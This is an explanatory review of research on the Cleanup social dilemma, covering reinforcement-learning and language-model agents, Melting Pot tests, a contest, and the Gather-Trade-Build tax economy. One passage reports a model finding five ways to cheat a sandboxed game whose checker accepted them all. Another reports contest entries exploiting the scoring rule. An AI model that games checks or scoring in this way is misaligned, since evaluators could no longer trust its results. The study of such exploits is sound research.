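| DeepMind's original, 2018 | 5 | 23 × 16 in a later study | 15 × 15 squares | Yes | Target loses 50 points, firer loses 1 | Time only |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | 7 × 7 or 10 × 10 | Whole map | No | None | Time only |
| Agapiou and colleagues, 2022 | 7 | Not stated | 11 × 11 squares, mostly ahead | Yes | Target is out for 50 steps | Time only |
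| *SocialJax*, 2025 | 7 | Not stated | 11 × 11 squares | Not stated | Not stated | Time only |
| Gallego, 2026 | 10 | "Large" variant | Full state of the game | Yes | Target loses 50 points and is out for 25 steps, firer loses 1 | 1 point per shot |

Some of these differences only change the scale of the scores. A larger orchard grows more apples, and a longer episode gives agents more time to pick them. Researchers also report scores in different units. Gallego's best Cleanup result, 2.75, is the whole group's reward per step. Over 1,000 steps, that makes 2,750 points for the group, or 275 for each of its ten agents.

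Converting the units doesn't correct for differences that make the game easier or harder to learn. An agent that sees the whole map can watch apples appear while it cleans, which makes credit assignment easier. An agent that always faces the river never has to learn to aim. The penalty beam also differs, since fines can push a group's total below zero in the original, while in Melting Pot the target of a hit loses time but no points.

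Deducting points for cleaning may make Cleanup more like a Prisoner's Dilemma than a game of Chicken. The original game meets only the greed condition. If an agent loses a point for each shot, a lone cleaner can easily finish below zero, while agents in a group that never cleans finish at zero. The game could then meet the fear condition too.

Negative rewards can also push the usual measure of equality outside its normal range of 0 to 1. Suppose a harvester ends with 10 points and a cleaner with −8. Their total is 2 and the gap between them is 18, so the formula gives 1 − 36/8, or −3.5. Gallego reports values as low as −15.9. Such a value shows that some agents lost points while others gained, but it can't be compared with an equality of 0.6 from a version where cleaning carries no penalty.

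### Faster training

Training agents in Melting Pot takes a lot of computing power, because they need up to a billion steps and the games run on ordinary processors. SocialJax (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) is a rewrite of nine games, most of them from Melting Pot, in JAX, a Python library that can run numerical programs on graphics processors.

SocialJax gains its speed by running thousands of copies of a game at once. With agents acting at random, a single copy of Clean Up runs at about 1,100 steps per second in SocialJax, compared with 2,700 in Melting Pot. With 4,096 copies in parallel, SocialJax reaches 610,000 steps per second.

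*SocialJax* reports training at least 50 times faster than the baselines that come with Melting Pot, which use the software library RLlib. Both ran on a machine with 14 processor cores and one graphics card. For Clean Up, training was 50 to 140 times faster. The paper's appendix gives a wider range of 30 to 800 times across its comparisons, and the researchers estimated the slower systems' training times from their speed instead of running them to the end. The comparison is also uneven because Melting Pot gives each agent an image of 88 by 88 pixels, while SocialJax gives each agent an 11 by 11 grid of numbers, which takes much less processing. Even so, a 50-fold speed-up cuts a week's training to a few hours.

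The baseline results on Clean Up are a clear case of self-interested learners failing. The researchers trained agents with PPO and varied how much each agent valued an apple picked by somebody else:

| Value of another agent's apple, relative to own | Collective return |
|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 ± 90 |

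Groups trained on a common reward get apples to grow, but groups in the best mixture, whose agents value their own apples twice as much as other agents', collect almost twice as many. Both scored about the same on the paper's measure of cleaning, 110 for common reward and 107 for the mixture. The extra apples therefore seem to come from better picking rather than a cleaner river, which fits the credit-assignment problem that shared rewards create.

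A return of exactly zero is surprising, though, because the paper also says the river is uncontaminated for the first 50 steps, so apples would grow for a while even if nobody cleaned. The statement probably means that no *new* waste appears in those steps, and that the river starts dirty, as it did in 2018.

The Schelling diagram for this version shows averages over 30 episodes, with free-riders trained on individual reward and cooperators on common reward. Like the 2018 diagram, it shows greed. It also shows that apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, whereas in the human groups a person still gained by cooperating alone. The difference matters because, when one cleaner achieves nothing, no member of a group of free-riders can gain by switching first. The group may then be stuck because of its incentives as well as a failure to learn.

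The threshold of three may be due more to these particular cooperators than to the rules. They learned in groups where all seven agents shared the work, so each may clean only part of the time. According to Agapiou and colleagues, two players cleaning at once are enough for the fastest apple growth in Melting Pot's Clean Up. A dedicated cleaner might therefore do better alone than the diagram suggests.

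### Playing with strangers

Most of the experiments described so far tested agents with partners from their own training. Melting Pot's main contribution is a test with unfamiliar ones. Researchers may train their agents on a game for as long as they like, and in any way they like. The agents then join a fixed "background population" of bots that they have never met, and they don't learn any further during the test. If $m$ of the players are agents under test and $R_i$ is the reward of agent $i$, the score is

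$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i$$

The bots' rewards don't count. In Melting Pot's "resident mode", the tested agents outnumber the bots and have to keep cooperating with each other when a few unfamiliar bots join them. In "visitor mode", the bots are in the majority, and the tested agents have to work out how the bots behave and fit in.

To build the bots, DeepMind trained neural networks to follow simple goals, such as cleaning or eating, and wrote short scripts to switch between the goals. Clean Up has nine scenarios, each with seven players:

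| Tested agents | Bots | What the bots do | What works well for the tested agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean most of the time, whatever the others do | Eat and leave the river to the bots |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | All clean at once, then return before the bots have eaten everything |
| 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, eat for 200, and so on | Clean while the bots eat |
| 3 | 4 | The same, but start by eating | Clean while the bots eat, without panicking at the start |
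| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others do | At least two clean some of the time |
| 6 | 1 | The same, but always cleans for the first 200 steps | At least two clean some of the time |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least three others do | At least three clean some of the time |
| 5 | 2 | Clean when at least three others do | At least three clean some of the time |
| 2 | 5 | Clean when at least three others do | Get the bots started, then eat |

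The last scenario's description is puzzling because it calls for at least three individuals to clean at the start, although only two tested agents are present. Once the five bots are cleaning, however, they keep each other cleaning.

No fixed habit works in all nine scenarios, because an agent that always cleans wastes its time among altruists and one that always eats gets little food among free-riders. A group can do very well in training without learning to tell these situations apart, since its members have only needed to respond to each other.

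Specialisation is a particular risk. Suppose a group of seven has learned the efficient division of labour, with two permanent cleaners and five permanent harvesters. In their tests, Agapiou and colleagues filled each place by drawing at random, with replacement, from the trained agents. In the scenario with three free-riding bots, the chance that all four tested agents are harvesters is $(5/7)^4$, or 26%. Nobody would clean in those episodes, even though the group kept its river clean throughout training.

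Many remedies for free-riding also depend on the partners. Agents given a sense of guilt do badly among selfish ones, and contracts don't help when the partner is a bot that can't sign them.

Agapiou and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for a billion steps each, with three runs per game. They also trained "prosocial" variants, in which the agents shared their rewards. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random. Across all the games, however, prosocial agents did slightly worse than self-interested ones, so training with shared rewards does not reliably help agents do well with unfamiliar partners.

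To set an upper limit for each scenario, the researchers also trained self-interested "exploiters" on the test itself. With three free-riding bots in Clean Up, even the exploiters did no better than random. The likelier explanation is the ordinary difficulty of learning to clean, since the exploiters had practised with those bots, which rules out unfamiliarity.

### A contest won by hand-written rules

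In 2023, researchers from DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several universities turned the test into a public competition. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports that more than 600 people took part. Entrants submitted agents for four games, including Clean Up, and could practise on 22 public scenarios. The final ranking used the average score on 51 hidden scenarios, each run for 80 episodes. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best 2022 baseline.

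The winning team wrote separate rules for each game and used no learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules for Clean Up. At the start, the agents walk to the west wall and line up side by side. On step 35, the two nearest to the water become cleaners and the others in the line harvest for the rest of the episode. A cleaner switches to apples if it has seen no waste for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It goes back to cleaning after three steps in the orchard without seeing an apple.

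These rules solve several problems that learning agents find hard. The agents don't have to discover that cleaning makes apples grow, because the programmer already knows it. The line at the wall determines who does what, and the cleaners stop if strangers are doing the job. But the rules work only because a person understood the game and adjusted the rules after watching the agents play. The win is therefore very weak evidence about how cooperation might emerge among learning agents.

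The scoring rule also rewarded some behaviour that the organisers didn't want. In a Clean Up scenario with bots that clean in return when others clean, some submitted agents lined up to recognise each other, got a bot to start cleaning, and then only ate apples. In Territory, a game about claiming land, two agents eliminated the only bot and then divided the map between them. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with poor returns, especially those teams that used hand-written rules.

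Agapiou and colleagues counted only the tested agents' rewards because some of Melting Pot's games are purely competitive, and in those games everyone's rewards always sum to zero. This reason doesn't apply to Clean Up, where the total would be a sensible second measure. Agapiou and colleagues had also suggested checking how the bots fare, but the contest didn't use this in its ranking.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later used the results to estimate how likely each entry was to succeed when a given social skill was needed and when it wasn't. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The high-scoring entries stood out mainly when the skills were not needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions.

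This is good reason to doubt that the contest ranked teams by their ability to cooperate, but the estimates are rough. Some of the skills were needed in only a few scenarios, and the model didn't account for differences between the four games. An entry that was bad at one game could therefore appear to lack whatever skill that game's scenarios required. The analysis also doesn't give separate results for Clean Up.

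Trivedi and colleagues concluded that a future contest should rank teams on each game separately, vary the hidden scenarios more and use several measures of social welfare. The original contest's successor, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), still tested agents with unfamiliar partners, but it replaced the grid worlds with social situations for agents built on language models.

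## Language models as players and as authors of strategies in Cleanup

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play Cleanup without any training on the game. Another program describes the situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the game advances by one step. A reinforcement learner has to discover by trial and error that cleaning the river makes apples grow, but a language model can read this in its instructions. This removes much of the credit-assignment problem, but the incentive to free-ride remains.

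Researchers have also had language models write the players' strategies as code before the game begins. This method has produced some very fair divisions of labour, partly because it changes the problem.

### A river with hidden rules

If the instructions explain everything, Cleanup tests only whether a model will do a job it already understands. *OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, therefore hides some of the rules. Its version of the game, OpenCleanup, still rewards agents only for apples, which need a clean river to grow, but the agents have to work out how to clean the river.

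Waste comes in five colours and three shades, which makes 15 types. An agent has to turn dark waste into medium waste, medium into light, and light into clean water. To do any of this it needs a working tool, which it makes by picking up two basic tools in the right order. There are four basic tools, and an agent can pick up the same one twice, so there are 16 ordered pairs. Seven of them work:

- five pairs each clear light waste of one particular colour;
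- one pair turns medium waste of any colour into light waste;
- one pair turns dark waste of any colour into medium waste.

The other nine do nothing. At the start of each episode the game assigns the seven effects to pairs at random, so the number of possible rule sets is

$$16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13 \times 12 \times 11 \times 10 = 57{,}657{,}600$$

The task is easier than this number makes it look. An agent has only 16 pairs to try, and because one colour of waste dominates in each episode, three of the seven tools do most of the cleaning. The large number is useful mainly because it means no model can have memorised the answer. Familiarity is a concern in this kind of test. *CoopEval* suggests that language models may do best in the Prisoner's Dilemma either because it is simple or because it is so common in their training texts.

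Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each. Each trial starts with a dirty river and no apples, but the map and the tool rules stay the same, so what an agent learns in one trial is useful in the next.

### What the model reads and what it sends back

On each step, each agent's model receives a fixed set of instructions and a description of the current situation, which contains

- a text map of the 11 by 11 squares in view, most of them ahead of the agent;
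- the actions it can take now and what each would do immediately;
- a record of every pair the agent has fired and its effect on each type of waste;
- its own last 15 steps, and what it has seen the other agents do;
- a summary of each earlier trial, and the agent's own notes.

The model replies with a short reason, a current goal, at most one change to its notes, and the number of one action. If the reply is invalid, the agent stands still for that step. At the end of a trial, the model condenses its notes into a short list of lessons and plans. Only this list, the record of tools, and the trial summaries carry over to the next trial.

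Each agent reads in its instructions that its score is the number of apples it eats, that cleaning helps everyone, and that apples go to whoever gets there first. Agents can't talk to each other or see each other's scores, and OpenCleanup has no beam for punishing free-riders. This rules out the remedies described in earlier sections, such as payments, contracts and fines. An agent can only watch who cleans and decide how to respond.

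### Better tools, then less cleaning

The researchers tested eight models, each in teams of five copies of the same model. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Agents spent between 15% and 33% of the first trial testing tools, and most teams needed about 60 to 70 steps to clear their first square of waste. In later trials, when the agents had already learned what worked, most teams cleared a square within 25 steps.

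After that, the models diverged:

| Team of five | First apple eaten in trial 1 | First apple eaten in trials 2–5 (average) | Change from trial 2 to trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Step 157 | Step 47 | Cleaning stayed high, returns held up |
| Gemma 4 31B | Step 170 | Step 75 | Cleaning stayed high, returns held up |
| GPT-6-Sol | Step 145 | Step 74 | Less cleaning, lower returns |
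| GPT-6-Luna | Step 142 | Step 94 | Less cleaning, lower returns |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Step 209 | Step 179 | Less cleaning, lower returns |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Step 299 | Step 188 | Less cleaning, lower returns |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Step 237 | Step 153 | Slightly less cleaning, lower returns |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Step 390 | Step 257 | More cleaning as it learned the tools |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most, and its teams also had one of the most even distributions of apples.

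Several of the other models cleaned less, but not for lack of skill. GPT-6-Sol used 1.36 steps to make tools for every square it cleared or lightened, the best figure of the eight models and slightly better than Claude's 1.58. Its agents knew how to clean but did less of it as the trials went on.

Their notes suggest why. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6-Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without firing a shot or entering the river. It also wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." A teammate had cleared 49 squares in the same trial and eaten nothing. *OpenSocialJax* attributes this behavior partly to what the agents can see. An agent's score shows only its own apples, so after a good trial the agent may credit its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the harvest possible. This would be a credit-assignment problem again,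 but between trials instead of between steps.

A simpler explanation is that these agents understood the game well. Their instructions were to collect apples for themselves, and an agent gets more apples by free-riding when others clean. The researchers checked this with a Schelling diagram, using GPT-6-Luna for all five agents. They told some agents to care about the group and others only about their own score. The selfish agents could still clean, unlike the free-riders in the 2018 diagram. The result again showed greed but not fear, so the game looks more like Chicken than the Prisoner's Dilemma, as it did in the human groups.

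The notes are better evidence than an explanation a model gives afterwards, because each agent rereads its notes on every step. But an agent doesn't always follow them. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to make a tool and clear a strip of waste in the third trial, then cleared none. Dislike of inequality, which Hughes and colleagues built into their agents, may matter little to language models. It was almost never among the reasons behind their decisions in the simpler games of *CoopEval*, and an agent in OpenCleanup can't see the others' scores.

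### Counting the cleaners

To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, *OpenSocialJax* uses the effective number of cleaners. If agent $i$ does a share $s_i$ of the team's cleaning, this is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Suppose a team of five clears 100 squares, with individual counts of 40, 40, 10, 10 and 0. The squared shares sum to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34, so the effective number of cleaners is 1 / 0.34, or 2.9. Four agents did some cleaning, but the work was about as concentrated as if three had split it equally. The number ranges from 1, when one agent does all the cleaning, to 5, when all five do the same amount.

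The number of agents sharing the work fell from trial to trial for nearly every model, including Claude, whose teams shared it most widely. The number rose only for Qwen3.5-4B, apparently because its agents were still learning the tools.

A fall in the effective number of cleaners can reflect specialisation as well as free-riding. The number is 2 whether two agents clear 50 squares each or only 20 each, although the river stays much dirtier in the second case. The researchers therefore also looked at total cleaning, which is the basis for the last column of the table. If total cleaning and returns both hold up, a smaller group of cleaners probably reflects specialisation, but if both fall, free-riding is the better explanation.

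The measure also misses some of the work in this game, because it counts only squares of waste *cleared*, which in the game's messages means light waste turned into water. An agent that only lightens dark waste would count as doing nothing. In a record from one GPT-6-Sol team, a player saw agent C turn 4 dark squares medium, agent E turn 11 medium squares light, and agent D clear 12 light squares. By squares cleared, D did all the work and the effective number is 1. If every change of shade counts, the shares are 4/27, 11/27 and 12/27, and the effective number is 2.6. Some of the reported concentration may therefore reflect agents splitting the work into stages, with only the last stage counted. The drop in total cleaning doesn't have this problem, because it measures the combined result of all the stages.

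### One willing cleaner among free-riders

The researchers also put five models into one team: Claude, GPT-6-Sol, DeepSeek, GLM and the larger of the two Qwen models. Claude did a growing share of the cleaning over the five trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The river stayed clean enough for the mixed team to collect more apples than any team made up of a single model, except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

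*OpenSocialJax* concludes that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good at its own expense. The word "single" slightly overstates the result, because in one of the three episodes Claude's agent noted that three of the other four agents were lightening waste and only agent D never cleaned. Claude saw that its best contribution was to finish the squares the others had started.

It's also unclear whether Claude was being generous. That depends on whether it would have earned more in the mixed team by going to the orchard instead of cleaning. Its return was low compared with a team in which everybody cleaned, but that option was no longer available. In a game like Chicken, an agent that cares only about its own apples may do best to clean when the others won't. An extra run in which Claude's agent stops cleaning would show whether cleaning lowered its return.

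In OpenHarvest, a version of Harvest with similar hidden rules, every team stripped the orchard before the trial ended, but teams made up only of Claude agents kept it alive much longer than the other teams did. In the mixed team, Claude stopped leaving apples so that the orchard could regrow, because the other agents ate them.

These results come from only three seeds per model, each a random combination of map and hidden rules. An episode can take 10,000 calls to a model (five agents, five trials, 400 steps), which makes larger samples expensive. Every model played the same three combinations, so none had an easier set, but with so few episodes the order of the middling models could easily change. The settings also differed. DeepSeek played with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, because the reasoning tended to run too long, so its low score may be a poor measure of what the model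 can do. The rise after the first trial is more reliable, since almost all the models show it and it can be explained from the tool records.

### Writing the player instead of being it

Gallego has a language model write a short Python program instead of playing the game. The program takes the complete state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action. All ten agents run this program. Gallego uses the version of Cleanup in which an agent loses a point each time it fires the cleaning beam.

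The model improves its program in a loop:

1. It writes a program, using a description of the game and, after the first round, its previous program and the results.
2. A checker blocks dangerous code, such as attempts to read files, and runs the program for 50 steps to catch errors. If the program fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. Ten agents play with the program in five differently seeded episodes.
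4. The results go back to the model, which writes a new version.

Gallego ran three rounds of revision and compared two kinds of feedback. With the sparse kind, the model saw only the average reward per agent. With the richer kind, it also saw the efficiency, equality and peacefulness of the group, and its "sustainability", which is the average time step at which agents collect rewards. The instruction to maximise reward per agent was the same in both cases. These are averages over three runs for each setting:

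| Model writing the program | Feedback | Group's points per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (first attempt) | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average reward | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None (first attempt) | −1.01 | −3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average reward | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 |

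Richer feedback helped Gemini by 54% and Claude by 20%. Gallego's explanation is that two opposite mistakes can produce the same average reward. For example, if a program with one cleaner and a program with eight both earned 100 points per agent (invented numbers), the average alone wouldn't show whether to add or remove cleaners. Having too few cleaners lowers sustainability because apples run out early, while having too many lowers equality because most of the group cleans and only a few agents eat.

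The programs fit this explanation. In a typical program written with sparse feedback, only four of the ten agents cleaned, each at its own fixed pollution level. With richer feedback, Gemini wrote programs that sent more agents to the river as pollution rose and moved each cleaner to a spot where one shot would hit as much waste as possible. But the score ranges overlap, with Gemini scoring from 1.16 to 2.57 with sparse feedback and from 1.44 to 3.49 with richer feedback. The experiment also did not give the model one social measure at a time, which would show whether sustainability and equality account for the higher scores.

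Because the programs have direct access to the running game, they could also cheat. Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. One moved its agent straight onto apples, which raised the agent's reward from 104 to 1,000 against nine agents running a good program. The checker accepted all five. Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs, where no model was asked to cheat.

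### Letting another model redesign the loop

Someone still has to write the instructions, choose the feedback and supply useful helper functions. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego's follow-up, gives this job to a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent. The agent edits these parts, runs the whole loop, and keeps a change only if the resulting program scores higher in new episodes. It can't alter the game or the scoring.

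The score to improve was the group's total in four of the eight Cleanup runs and the worst-off agent's return in the other four. Each redesigned row below is an average over two runs.

| Model writing the program | System | Group's points per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Redesigned for the total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
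| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Redesigned for the worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Redesigned for the total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Redesigned for the worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

(Gemini's original system scores 1.93 here and 2.75 in the earlier paper, although the design is nominally the same. The difference is a useful warning about how much these results vary, and the figures are best compared within one paper.)

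With Gemini, fairness reduced the group's total points by about 1%, and the worst-off agent went from losing 211 points to gaining 290. With Sonnet, fairness reduced the total by about 18%.

The best programs for the two goals divide the cleaning differently. Gemini's best program for the total gives the lowest-numbered agents the cleaning first and never rotates the job, so the same agents keep paying for it. In its best program for the worst-off agent, agent $a$ has at step $t$ the role

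$$\left(a + \lfloor t/50 \rfloor\right) \bmod 10$$

and whoever has role 1, 4 or 8 cleans. Every 50 steps all agents move on by one role. Over 1,000 steps each agent passes through all ten roles twice, so each is on duty for 300 steps.

Three of the four runs that optimized for the worst-off agent used this kind of rotation. In the fourth, all ten agents cleaned together when waste covered more than 22% of the river and went back to picking when it fell below 8%. None of the four runs that optimized for the total included a mechanism for fairness. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* presents this contrast as its main finding, since the coding agent's own instructions contain no mention of rotation. The contrast is real but not very surprising, because the coding agent was told which score to improve. The coding agent also put nearly the whole formula for rotation into Gemini's instructions,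 so Gemini did not invent it.

Changing the whole system worked better than changing only the instructions. With a similar number of test games, an existing method for improving prompts got Gemini to 1.34 points per step when the goal was to maximize the group's total. In one run of that method with Sonnet, where the goal was to help the worst-off agent, all the agents cleaned and none ate. The group lost 2.87 points per step but scored the maximum of 1.00 for equality.

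### When all the players run one program

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* cautions that one program controls all ten agents, so no agent decides whether to cooperate. The model is solving a scheduling problem for a group that will carry out whatever schedule it writes. The program can use each agent's number to make agents behave differently, but they can't have conflicting plans. The instruction to maximise reward per agent is also a group goal, since the average over ten agents is a tenth of the total. Cooperation in these experiments therefore results from joint optimisation and need not be an equilibrium among self-interested players.

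Under the programs that maximise the total score, the worst-off agent finishes around 200 points below zero. If nobody fined it, that agent could finish with zero by choosing a program that stands still all episode, so these programs are not a Nash equilibrium.

The fair rotation may not be one either. An agent that skipped its 300 steps of duty would avoid losing points by cleaning and have more time to pick apples, while two other agents kept cleaning during its shifts. The paper doesn't test this, but a simple test would be to give one of the ten agents a program that only picks apples and measure how much it gains.

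Gallego's experiments therefore test whether a language model can design a good division of labour for a group that is certain to follow it. OpenCleanup tests whether separate players, each with its own score and notes, will keep cleaning when they are free to stop. Its uniform teams fall between these two cases, because five copies of one model may reason alike and so coordinate more easily. The mixed team is the harder test of cooperation, and Claude ended up doing most of the cleaning in it.

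Programs written by language models can have competing interests if each player uses its own program. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tried this in three games much simpler than Cleanup. Three small models wrote thousands of programs, half under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who each ran one program and tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users who earned more.

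In their public-goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone, so a contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In groups of four, 40% of users had group-minded programs at the end, and welfare was 65% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, those figures were 11% and 4%. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

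## Gather-Trade-Build: the rules and what untaxed agents do

In Cleanup, some agent has to do work that earns it nothing, whereas in Gather-Trade-Build an agent that builds a house keeps the coins. Each agent has to learn whether it does better by building or by selling materials to a more skilled builder. Untaxed agents learn to divide this work sensibly, but they end up with very unequal incomes, and the tax planner is supposed to reduce this inequality.

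Zheng and colleagues list the game's settings in their 2021 preprint, and the journal version has the same rules. Their 2020 preprint differs in a few details, one of which affects how to interpret the results.

### Wood, stone and houses

The game has either four agents on a map of 25 by 25 squares or ten agents on a map of 40 by 40. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years, and each agent takes one action per step. Each agent sees the 11 by 11 squares around it, its own skills and possessions, and the state of the market.

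Wood and stone grow only on certain squares. An agent picks up a unit by walking onto it, and the empty square then has a 1% chance of growing a new one on each step. The average wait is 100 steps, so one square can supply about ten units in an episode. Agents also have a gathering skill, which sets their chance of getting a bonus unit with each pick-up, but Zheng and colleagues found that this skill had no effect on the agents' best strategy.

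Building a house uses one unit of wood and one of stone. The builder receives between 10 and 30 coins, depending on its building skill, which is fixed for the episode. The house stays on the map and blocks other agents. No square can hold more than one house, so a builder has to move before building again.

The coins for a house come from outside the game, and Zheng and colleagues think of them as payments from a wider economy that isn't simulated. Trade only moves coins between agents, so the group's productivity depends entirely on who builds how many houses. One unit of wood and one of stone add 10 coins to the total if the agent who builds with them has the lowest possible skill, and 30 if the agent has the highest.

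Every action except standing still has a labour cost, which is the same for all agents:

- 0.21 for moving one square, and 0.21 for gathering a unit;
- 0.05 for placing an order on the market;
- 2.1 for building a house.

Building a house therefore takes as much labour as walking ten squares.

### The market

Agents trade through a continuous double auction, which works much like a stock exchange. An agent can place a bid to buy, or an ask to sell, one unit of wood or stone at any whole price from 0 to 10 coins. That makes 44 possible orders. An agent can also move in four directions, build or do nothing, so it has 50 actions in total. An order stays open for 50 steps unless another order matches it first. An agent can have up to five open orders for each material, and it can't offer coins or goods it doesn't have.

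A bid and an ask match if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Suppose the market has two open asks for stone, one at 3 coins and one at 7, and a new bid of 8 comes in. The market matches the bid with the cheaper ask. The older order sets the price, so the buyer pays 3 coins. If the bid had been there first and the ask of 3 had come later, the buyer would have paid 8.

The goods and coins change hands immediately, wherever the two agents are, so an agent can sell wood to a builder on the far side of the map without carrying it there.

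### Two kinds of map

In the Open-Quadrant map, water divides the world into four areas with passages between them. One area has both wood and stone, one has only wood, one has only stone, and one has neither. In the later versions of the game, an agent's starting area depends on its building skill. The least skilled quarter of the agents start in the wood-only area, the next quarter in the stone-only area, and the third quarter in the area with both materials. The most skilled quarter start in the empty area, with nothing to gather nearby. With four agents, one starts in each area.

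In the Split-World map, a strip of water that no agent can cross separates the top half, which has wood and stone, from the bottom half, which has only stone. Agents in the bottom half have to buy all the wood they use. Zheng and colleagues ran four versions of this map, each with ten agents, and varied which agents started in the top half. In one version it was the three most skilled, in another the three least skilled, and in a third the two ranked in the middle by skill.

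### When building stops being worthwhile

An agent's reward on each step is the change in its utility, which rises with the coins it owns and falls with the labour it has done:

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

Here $C$ is the agent's coins after any taxes, $L$ is its total labour so far, and $\eta = 0.23$ determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. An additional coin is worth $C^{-\eta}$ in utility, which is about 0.35 for an agent with 100 coins and 0.21 for an agent with 885. Utility falls linearly with labour, so building the hundredth house lowers it by as much as building the first.

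This gives a rough stopping point. An agent that earns $p$ coins per house and pays a flat tax at rate $\tau$ gains about $(1-\tau)\,p\,C^{-\eta}$ from the next house. If the house takes labour $\ell$, building is worthwhile until the agent's coins reach

$$C^* = \left(\frac{(1-\tau)\,p}{\ell}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

If we count only the labour of building, this is $(10/2.1)^{1/0.23}$, or about 885 coins, for an untaxed agent that earns 10 coins per house. The agent would build about 88 houses to earn that much. A 50% tax lowers the figure to about 43 coins after tax, or about 87 before tax, so the agent would build only about nine houses.

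The effect is so large because the exponent $1/\eta$ is more than 4. Halving the pay for a house divides the stopping point by about 20, and so does doubling the labour. The labour of gathering is therefore important, since eight moves and two pick-ups to get the materials for one house add 2.1 to an agent's labour and double the total.

| Coins per house | Labour counted | Stopping point without tax | Stopping point with a 50% tax |
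|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Building only | 885 | 43 |
| 10 | Building and gathering | 43 | 2 |
| 22 | Building only | 27,300 | 1,340 |
| 22 | Building and gathering | 1,340 | 66 |

A low-skilled agent that has to gather its own materials therefore has little reason to build more than a few houses, even without a tax. The most skilled agents would run out of time long before reaching the highest figure in the table.

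These numbers illustrate the incentive and aren't predictions of what the agents will do. The calculation assumes an agent can build a fraction of a house, and it leaves out the time limit, the discounting of later rewards, and redistribution. In a group of four, each agent gets back a quarter of its own tax, so it loses less per house. But it also receives a share of the others' taxes, which makes it richer, so another house is worth less to it. In the game, the planner also sets a separate rate for each income bracket instead of one flat rate.

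The result is also very sensitive to $\eta$. In *EconoJax*, a much faster remake of the game without a map, Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2024) set $\eta$ to 0.27, which they described as the original value. With that setting and the original labour costs, the untaxed agent in the first row would stop at 324 coins instead of 885. Ponse and colleagues warn that the agents' behaviour depends heavily on hand-chosen settings like this one.

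Labour costs also make the game hard to learn. An agent that moved on every step of an episode would lose 210 points of utility, about as much as it would gain from its first 740 coins. An untrained agent moves a lot and builds little, so it could easily learn to do nothing. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs gradually during training.

### A division of labour without taxes

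Zheng and colleagues call the untaxed game the free market. In the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues follow four trained agents through one episode, with the following results:

| Coins per house | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 11.3 | Gathered wood and sold it |
| 13.3 | Gathered stone and sold it |
| 16.5 | Built several houses early on, then gathered and sold |
| 22.2 | Built houses almost all the time, mostly from materials it bought |

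They describe this pattern as typical. The journal version shows a similar episode, in which the most skilled agent built and the other three gathered. The builder did the most work but also earned the most coins and had the highest utility.

An example shows why both sides gain from this arrangement. Suppose wood and stone sell for 4 coins each, and gathering one of each takes 2.1 labour, as before. An agent that earns 10 coins per house spends 4.2 labour in total if it builds with its materials, so it gets 2.4 coins per unit of labour. If it sells them instead, it gets 8 coins for 2.2 labour, or 3.6 coins per unit.

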